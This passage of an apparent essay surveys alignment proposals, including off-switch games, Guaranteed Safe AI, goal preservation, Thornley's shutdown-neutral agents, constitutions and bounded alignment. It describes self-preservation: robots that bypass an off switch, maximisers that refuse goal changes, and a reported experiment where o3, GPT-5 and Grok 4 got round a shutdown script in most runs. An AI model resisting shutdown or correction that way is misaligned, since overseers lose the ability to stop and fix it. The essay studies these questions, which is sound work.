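Deferring beats switching off as long as e is below 5/11, or about 45%, so a very uncertain robot will defer even to an unreliable human. Suppose instead that the robot is 99% sure the plan is worth +10. Acting is then worth 9.78 and deferring 9.9 − 10.02e, so the robot defers only if the human errs less than about 1.2% of the time. If the robot is completely sure, it will bypass the switch if the human has any chance of erring.

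A robot sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident will also refuse to let adults switch it off. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because it would then ignore good evidence about what people want and be less useful. In simulations, the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

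The other half of the assumption, that the human has settled values, is harder to relax. Suppose she has no settled view on whether coffee is worth a muddy carpet, and allows the plan or stops it depending on her mood. Her answer then doesn't depend on the plan's value. If she allows it half the time, deferring is worth 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so the robot switches itself off. If the two values were +12 and −10, acting would be worth 1 and deferring 0.5, so the robot would go ahead without asking. The model also treats the values as facts about the human that the robot hasn't yet discovered. If there are no such facts, it is unclear what the values refer to, and the robot can't learn them from her answer or anything else.

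Deference can fail even if the human has a definite utility and never makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, and an AI that helps a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play. For example, suppose the coffee robot knows whether the cup it is carrying is decaffeinated or strong, the user knows whether she wants to sleep or stay awake, and neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely.

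| Cup | Value if she wants to sleep | Value if she wants to stay awake |
|---|---|---|
| Decaffeinated | +3 | −1 |
| Strong | −5 | +3 |

If the robot always asks before serving, she can't tell which cup it has. She does best to refuse when she wants to sleep and accept when she wants to stay awake, which is worth 0.5 on average. The pair does better if the robot serves decaffeinated coffee without asking and asks only about strong coffee. She then knows the coffee is strong whenever the robot asks, so she can answer correctly, and the average rises to 1.25. Under the best policy for her, the robot therefore serves coffee in half of all cases without giving her a chance to stop it.

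A robot may also have other ways to learn what the human wants. If it could learn the plan's value from her diary, it would get the same 5 without her, and waiting for her decision would only add the risk of a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide. Arbital calls the general difficulty the "problem of fully updated deference". A robot defers because it expects to learn something, so it stops deferring once it thinks it has learned all it can, even if what it has learned is wrong.

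### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less than a full utility function in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that developers of sufficiently risky or capable AI should have to demonstrate safety to at least the same standard. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
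- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the coffee robot, the specification might be "the probability of damaging the carpet is at most 0.001 per trip". The verifier would reject the route through the living room and accept the hallway. The specification doesn't need to rank the acceptable routes or define a trade-off between coffee and carpet damage. People could also agree on it without sharing a view of the good life, since most want to avoid the same disasters.

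The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is correct, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The proof then supports an overall bound of only about 1%, which is ten thousand times the proven figure. A tighter proof would barely lower that bound, whereas a better model would. The problem is manageable for a chip or a bridge, because engineers know the relevant physics well, but it is much harder for an AI that talks to millions of people.

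The specification can also leave things out, and a system optimising within the specification's limits may exploit the omission. For example, a robot with a rule against damaging carpets can still ruin the sofa. However, an incomplete constraint usually does less damage than an incomplete objective, because the system gains nothing by going beyond what the constraint requires. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal doesn't require the system to be a utility maximiser, but like the other proposals, it uses a formal standard that people have to get right before they rely on it.

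### Would a maximiser protect its goal?

Most of these proposals matter only if the AI keeps the goal it is given. The usual argument that it will is that an AI judges any proposed change to its goal by its current utility function. Suppose the coffee robot expects to deliver 0.95 cups a day, or about 347 a year, and someone offers to change its goal to making tea. It predicts that it would then deliver no coffee, so it refuses. A reply in the forum discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want anyone to be killed.

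The argument is valid for an agent that judges every change by its current utility function and cares only about outcomes that the change would make worse. It gives no reason to think the goal is good. For a designer, this means a correct goal would be safe from later interference, but a mistaken one would be very hard to fix.

Other agents can make it worthwhile for a machine to change its goal. Häggström's paperclip maximiser gave up its goal because a more powerful AI offered it paperclips for doing so, and he and two colleagues have argued that bargaining and blackmail create a more general incentive to change goals. Suppose a machine has 100 paperclips, and a blackmailer threatens to destroy 80 unless it hands over 30. Giving in leaves 70 and refusing leaves 20, so the machine gives in. If it could adopt a utility function that ranks giving in below any loss, and the blackmailer could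 see this, the threat would be pointless and the machine would keep all 100. The change is therefore worthwhile under its original function. This remains true even if the blackmailer might carry out the threat anyway, as long as the chance of that is below 37.5%.

This is a counterexample to the claim that a maximiser never changes its goal. It gives no reason to expect the new goal to be kinder, and it holds only if others can observe the utility function to some degree. But it complicates any plan to specify a goal once and rely on it, because the pressure to change would come from the machine's environment rather than from a flaw in the specification.

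Two philosophers object to the argument itself. Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops, because what a goal means to an agent depends on that understanding. Petersen, who proposed coherence as a standard for revising goals, similarly thinks a machine with a complex goal has to work out what the goal is and can't simply protect a finished version. Both objections apply to a system that has to interpret its goal, such as a language model with an instruction in English. They are weaker against Omohundro's two-part agent, whose utility function needs no interpretation.

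Dennis, replying to Totschnig, accepts that a rational agent can choose an action that changes its goal, but denies that an agent must be able to change its goal to be fully autonomous. Dennis also doubts that a real AI would be purely rational in the sense of always maximising a utility function. On this view, the coffee and tea calculation is sound but may apply to few actual machines.

A machine in an assistance game constantly updates its estimate of the utility function. One person in the forum discussion contrasts it with the dogmatic maximiser. The machine might be 95% sure that fetching coffee is worth +1 but see a 5% chance that it has badly misunderstood people and that the act is worth −10^25, so it investigates before acting. Such caution is fragile, because if the machine can never push the chance of catastrophe below one in 10^25, it will never fetch coffee. Its underlying aim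 of satisfying human preferences also stays fixed. If the designers define "human" or "preference" badly, the machine has the same reason as any other maximiser to resist correction.

### Why expect a fixed goal at all?

*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* questions whether a general AI would have a "wrapper", an outermost process that uses all of the AI's skills to pursue one permanent goal. In this picture, everything the AI visibly achieves comes from its skills. A paperclip maximiser wins at chess because it can play chess, since its final goal contains no information about openings. Humans have powerful general skills without a wrapper, and often welcome changes in what they care about. The argument about Gandhi explains why an agent with a wrapper would keep its goal, but not why training would produce a wrapper.

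One argument for assuming stability is that agents with unstable goals tend to become stable. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants different things from the human. Each wastes effort undoing what the other has done, so human Alice may lock up the werewolf or look for a cure, or the two may agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Either outcome is more stable and more effective than the original arrangement.

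The story assumes that each version of Alice already has a clear goal and can plan to enforce it. Another participant doubts that learning systems start out that way, and describes their values as varied, dependent on the situation, and changing with experience. When such a system meets a new kind of problem, it may adopt a new value that fits well with its old ones, much as people do when they take up moral philosophy. It could then partly share human values, and even partial agreement would be worth having, whereas a single fixed goal is either right or wrong.

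The evidence from language models favours this second description for now, since their fitted utilities change between a school essay and a news article. Later systems may still become more stable, and developers who want reliable agents have a commercial reason to make them so. A system also doesn't need a permanent goal to be dangerous. As another reply notes, a mind whose goals keep changing will still find money, computing power and freedom from interference useful at each stage.

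### How common the assumption is

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how researchers treat values in practice. They started with four influential papers on aligning AI, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two of the team annotated each paper. Their main results were:

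- 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values.
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% used principles.
- 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.
- 53% treated values as static.
- 91% did not identify whose values the AI should follow.

The figure for utility maximisation is high partly because of how the team found the papers. All four starting papers are about training models on human judgements, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent in such methods. A researcher can use such a method as an approximation without believing that people have utility functions. The sample also provides little evidence about less common proposals such as QACI.

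The figure for static values is even less reliable. The annotators agreed on static values only 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13, compared with 84% and a kappa of 0.37 for utility maximisation. A kappa of 0 is the level of agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators also counted a paper as treating values as static if it mentioned change without explaining it.

The survey better supports the criticism that most of these papers optimise a number that stands for human values without explaining what the values are or whose they are. A reader therefore can't tell whether a higher number means better alignment. By contrast, *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a review that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* accepted in 2025, defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which leaves no final function to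 discover.

| Proposal | What must exist | Who specifies it, and in what form | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Idealised values on which people largely agree | Designers describe the process of reflection, so far in English | People may not converge, and "idealised" has no agreed meaning |
| Christiano's formal version | A simulated person who reaches a sound verdict | Designers write a mathematical definition based on brain data | The AI may be unable to reason about the result, and the person's values may drift |
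| QACI | A real question file and a person who could answer other questions well | Designers write the whole goal as mathematics | The search may find the wrong file, and no current AI accepts such a goal |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A reward function behind people's behaviour | People supply behaviour, and designers supply a model of how people plan | Behaviour and simplicity can't separate values from mistakes |
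| Assistance games | A definite human utility that guides what people do | Designers supply a prior and a model of the human | Confident robots stop deferring, and unsettled preferences give them nothing to learn |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | An accurate world model and a limit on acceptable harm, but no full utility function | Designers write both formally, and a verifier checks the system against them | The proof doesn't cover errors in the model or harms missing from the specification |

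## Alignment proposals that do without a single fixed utility function

In an assistance game, a robot has little to learn if the human it serves has no settled preferences. Some researchers assume that people usually lack settled preferences, and don't try to recover a complete utility function. They propose systems that leave some outcomes unranked, follow the norms of a job, or act on a written text that they interpret as they go.

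### Leaving some comparisons open

Some decisions affect how many people will exist as well as how well they live. A program that divides a hospital's money between fertility treatment and intensive care makes such decisions, at least implicitly. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making these decisions shouldn't have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense, because no complete ranking of populations satisfies all our strong intuitions about which are better.

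The simplest proof that Eckersley gives comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It uses four conditions:

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
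- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.

Suppose a million people at welfare 100 satisfy the quality condition, and 3 counts as very low. Consider four populations:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | A million people at 100 |
| B | The same million at 101, plus a huge group at 1 |
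| C | Everyone in B, all at 2 |
| D | Everyone in B, all at 3 |

B is at least as good as A by dominance addition. If the added group is large enough, C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion. D is better than C by egalitarian dominance, so D is better than A. But the quality condition makes A at least as good as D.

An AI that gives every population a single number must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Eckersley stresses that this applies to learned functions too. The people who train the AI would contradict themselves if asked to compare these populations in pairs, so collecting more of their judgements wouldn't remove the conflict.

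One alternative is to let the system treat some outcomes as incomparable, but it must do this for at least two of the four comparisons. If only A and D were incomparable, the other three conditions would still make D better than A.

A second alternative gives the system a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/4. For a contradiction with n steps, the bound is 1/n.

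The bound doesn't require a system to be uncertain. It allows a system to reject the quality condition outright, violating it with probability 1 and the other conditions with probability 0. Some philosophers accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley replies that people agree so little about which condition to give up that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a powerful system.

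The system also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. If it averages the utilities from several rankings and maximises the result, it is again using one complete ranking. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. A system that finds its options incomparable could also do nothing, choose at random or search for a better option. He concedes that none of these is ideal, and in a hospital, doing nothing is still a decision about who gets treatment.

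Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This seems doubtful, because a system may be uncertain about population ethics and still expect that staying switched on would help under every ranking it considers.

### Thornley's preferential gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, uses incomplete preferences to remove that incentive directly. The aim is a useful agent that tries neither to prevent nor to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the coffee robot could have three kinds of day:

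- Short: its owner switches it off at noon, after it has delivered 3 cups.
- Long-4: its owner switches it off in the evening, after 4 cups.
- Long-5: its owner switches it off in the evening, after 5 cups.

A useful robot prefers Long-5 to Long-4. We also want it to have no preference between Short and either long day, since such a preference could give it a reason to interfere with the switch. No utility function can represent these preferences, because Short would need the same utility as both Long-4 and Long-5, whose utilities differ.

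Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, which any small improvement to either option ends. If you are indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollars, you will take whichever one gets a fourth dollar. But someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may stay torn when one salary rises by a dollar.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, measured by the time until someone presses the shutdown button. Under uncertainty, such an agent should compare actions separately for each possible shutdown time. The table adapts one of Thornley's examples to the coffee robot.

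| Action | Chance of an early switch-off | Cups if early | Cups if late | Expected cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the switch | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because doing so delivers one more cup than blocking it, whether the switch-off comes early or late. Thornley expects the agent not to resist shutdown in other cases either, since resisting always uses time or energy that it could have spent on its task.

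The same rule makes the agent reckless. If, for any given shutdown time, stealing would bring in more money than working, the agent steals, even if its owner will almost certainly switch it off as a result. Thornley accepts this because an agent that avoided theft to stay on would also disable the switch to stay on. The owner can at least switch off an agent that steals and retrain it.

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is a version of the exploitation argument. Suppose the robot is due to have Long-5 and someone offers it Short instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then swap Short for Long-4, even though it prefers Long-5 to Long-4. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that gaps in preferences lead agents into such losing strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to the contrary. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*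 explains, the agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. A robot that has given up Long-5 would then refuse Long-4.

The drawback of this reply is that, after giving up Long-5, the robot behaves as if it prefers Short to Long-4, so one of its gaps has in effect closed. Thornley acknowledges that an agent facing a wide enough variety of choices would eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. In the discussion of Wentworth's post *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that this wouldn't bring back resistance, because the agent already prefers not resisting and closing a gap doesn't reverse an existing preference. That answer depends on the agent having learned the preference reliably.

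To train these agents, Thornley would have a robot repeat a task several times and erase its memory after each run. The reward for each run would be multiplied by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and n is the number of earlier runs of the same length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are ten runs, and each would otherwise earn 1. A robot that always chooses the long run earns an average of 0.65 per run, while one that chooses between two lengths by tossing a fair coin earns about 0.80. The robot can't alternate between the lengths because it doesn't remember its earlier choices.

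*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents could press a button to make the game longer. They learned to be nearly neutral about its length and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent plays each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, but it gets the maximum score because each result is the best possible for that length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. How much it matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. The owner of a household robot can get a long day's work from it by not pressing the switch, but a system that must keep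 itself running without supervision would lose more.

Thorstad also questions whether such training is necessary. A dog may want to eat something foul and still drop it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. This is a fair criticism of arguments that assume an agent doesn't care about disobeying. But Thornley intends the design as a safeguard for cases where developers have tried and failed to make an agent care.

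### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend preference gaps from the off switch to every change of task. Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 for each coffee and 0.4 for each clean oven, and tries to maximise its total. It has a reason to talk its owner out of asking for a clean oven. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this a context manipulation incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the robot complete preferences within any fixed schedule of tasks, but gaps between different schedules. If asked to clean the oven, it would try to do it well, but it wouldn't care whether it was asked. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

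The paper's main proposal is that an AI should carry out its tasks according to standards appropriate to its social role, rather than try to satisfy a person's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. It argues that preferences aren't basic, because people form them from reasons and values, often while making a decision. People can also judge whether something is good of its kind without wanting it, as when someone who hates coffee recognises a good waiter.

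*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this to the comparisons that developers collect for training. When a paid judge prefers one chatbot's answer to another's, the choice mostly shows which answer better meets some standard, not what the eventual user wants. On this reading, developers already align models with a role, although they may describe the result as human preferences. But the standard stays fixed once they collect the data, even as users and their circumstances change.

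Roles make agreement easier, because people with different ideas of a good life can still agree that a waiter shouldn't read customers' letters. But a role can still be a bad one. A company could clearly define the role of a debt-collecting agent, and the agent could fill it perfectly while ruining people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that the debtors are stakeholders too and must have a say. That is right in principle, but it replaces the problem of finding a utility function with the problem of getting powerful companies to negotiate with the people their systems affect.

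In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. To guard against paternalism, they would give individual users more say over what their systems aim for. One person might want strict obedience, while another authorises an assistant to hold them to their long-term goals. Those goals can conflict with what the user asks for in the moment. If a woman has asked for help giving up coffee and then orders one, the assistant still has to decide which request has more authority.

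### Constitutions and model specifications

Developers of language models already describe the role of an assistant in long documents. A constitution or model specification sets out in ordinary language how a model should behave. In Anthropic's original method, the text enters training in two stages:

1. The model drafts an answer, criticises it in light of a written principle and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers.
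2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

Suppose someone asks how to get a colleague to stop taking their coffee, and a model's first draft suggests adding a laxative. The model can identify that this violates a principle against helping people hurt others, even if the principle doesn't mention coffee or laxatives. The model's interpretation of the principle then becomes training data.

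These documents differ in how much they leave to judgement. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement in the constitution it published in January 2026, but also lists a few things the model must never do, such as help create biological weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec gives more weight to an order of authority. It has some rules that nobody can override, ranks developers' instructions above users', and makes many other behaviours defaults that people can change.

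Rules are easier to check than judgement. A camera can show whether a robot broke the rule "never enter the living room with muddy wheels". But that rule would keep a muddy robot out even if someone had collapsed in the living room. A robot that relies on judgement might do better in that case, but it might also routinely find excuses to enter with muddy wheels.

An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, shows what can happen when written instructions don't state which of them takes priority. They told 13 models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received notice that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

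Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem.

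Much of this behaviour therefore came from an ambiguous text rather than a fixed desire to keep running. But the same sentence was almost enough for two models and far from enough for a third. A developer can't predict a system's behaviour from the specification alone, because the behaviour also depends on the model. The experiment used models from 2025 and one harmless task, so it is weak evidence of what today's models would do with more at stake.

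Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, makes the more general objection that a constitution is limited by what its writers can imagine. This limits a general principle less than a list of prohibited acts, as the example of the conservationist's concept of a pest showed. But the writers can't check in advance how the model will apply a principle to every new case.

### Conversation, and alignment that is good enough

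LaCroix treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, which arises whenever one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. A user can clear up an ambiguous instruction by talking to the system, and LaCroix argues that this exchange of information matters more than giving the system the right incentives.

LaCroix concludes that such a problem comes from one party having information that the other lacks. Conflicting goals alone don't cause it, because in the standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done. The problem can also arise when the parties share a goal. Suppose you choose a number and a partner has to guess it, and you both win a prize if the guess is right. Your partner will probably fail unless you can tell them the number. Language is unusually good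 at closing such gaps in information, because people can combine words to express almost any level of detail.

The number game is a convincing example of how partners with the same goal can still fail. The claim about contracts is harder to apply to powerful AI, because a contract works only if the principal can reward the agent or hold it to the terms. If a machine can ignore both rewards and enforcement, knowing exactly what it intends to do won't be enough to control it.

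LaCroix doubts that language models have solved the problem, since on some accounts they learn the form of language without its meaning. Models now converse better than that doubt would have predicted. LaCroix also allows that a merely functional understanding could be enough to resolve some misalignment. In that case, the more serious problem now is that even when a model understands a request well, its user may have no practical way to check the thousands of steps it took to carry the request out.

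Minai thinks perfect alignment is impossible for any generally intelligent agent. A robot that could work in a nursing home would need to improvise, set its own subgoals and keep learning, and each of these abilities would also let it deceive or disobey. The realistic aim is bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily optimal. The term comes from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge look for options that are good enough.

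Minai proposes teaching values at every stage of training, as parents do with children. Current methods first train a capable model on a huge amount of data and then try to civilise it, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Minai regards jailbreaks as evidence that this later training has only a superficial effect.

People already trust colleagues and guide dogs that are well behaved but not perfect, but this standard is less reassuring at the scale of AI. A system that handles a billion requests a day and behaves acceptably 99.99% of the time still behaves unacceptably 100,000 times a day. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so they are more likely than people to all make the same mistake at once. Minai's definition doesn't limit how bad the rare failures can be. Minai also considers off switches futile for autonomous agents, so an agent of this kind might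 be hard to stop after a serious failure. Thornley's design would be a useful addition if it can survive the continuous learning that Minai expects.

### Has formal specification only moved?

All the trained systems in these proposals still learn from numbers. A model that follows a constitution acquired its dispositions by being trained to minimise a loss, and Thornley's agents learn from a reward. A critic can therefore say that these proposals have only moved the formal specification from the goal to the training. LaCroix argues similarly that early symbolic AI was brittle because programmers had to write a rule for every action. Machine learning made actions flexible, but developers still write the objective function by hand, so on this view the brittleness remains in the objective.

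The critic is right that formal mathematics remains, but it no longer has to define the goal. Bostrom's programmer needed a formula that defined happiness, whereas developers could use the same training loss with a completely different constitution.

A numerical reward also doesn't have to produce a system with a complete utility function. Thornley's reward is a single number for each run, but the policy that earns the most reward chooses at random between short and long runs and reliably chooses the better of two long ones. No utility function over single runs represents those preferences. By contrast, Eckersley's theorem applies to any network that outputs one number for each population, however informally people trained it. So whether a design escapes the limits of a utility function depends on how the trained system chooses among its options.

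The larger difference is in who interprets the goal, when they do it and how people can correct the result.

| Form of the goal | Who interprets it | When | How people correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic utility function | Its designers | Before the system runs | Edit the formula, if the system lets them |
| Frozen reward model | A network fitted to judges' choices | During training | Collect new judgements and retrain |
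| Constitution | The model that criticises and compares answers, then the trained model | During training and in use | Rewrite the text and retrain |
| Spoken request | The model that carries it out | While it acts | Tell it what it got wrong |

A designer who defines "the user has coffee" in advance has to anticipate whether decaf, chicory or coffee from a stranger's flask would count. A model that interprets the request in the kitchen can consider only the options available there and ask the user about anything unclear. But interpreting the goal this late also gives the model more power over what the goal means, and people can't inspect a finished definition before the system acts.

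The effect of a correction depends on which part of the system it changes. A user who tells a chatbot that it misunderstood can fix that conversation, but this doesn't change the model's training. A developer who rewrites the constitution has to train the model again, and what the model learned before still influences its behaviour alongside the new text. If the judges in training rewarded answers that only sounded polite, the model may have learned that this is what "polite" means. A clearer sentence in the constitution may not change its behaviour until someone also corrects the judgements.
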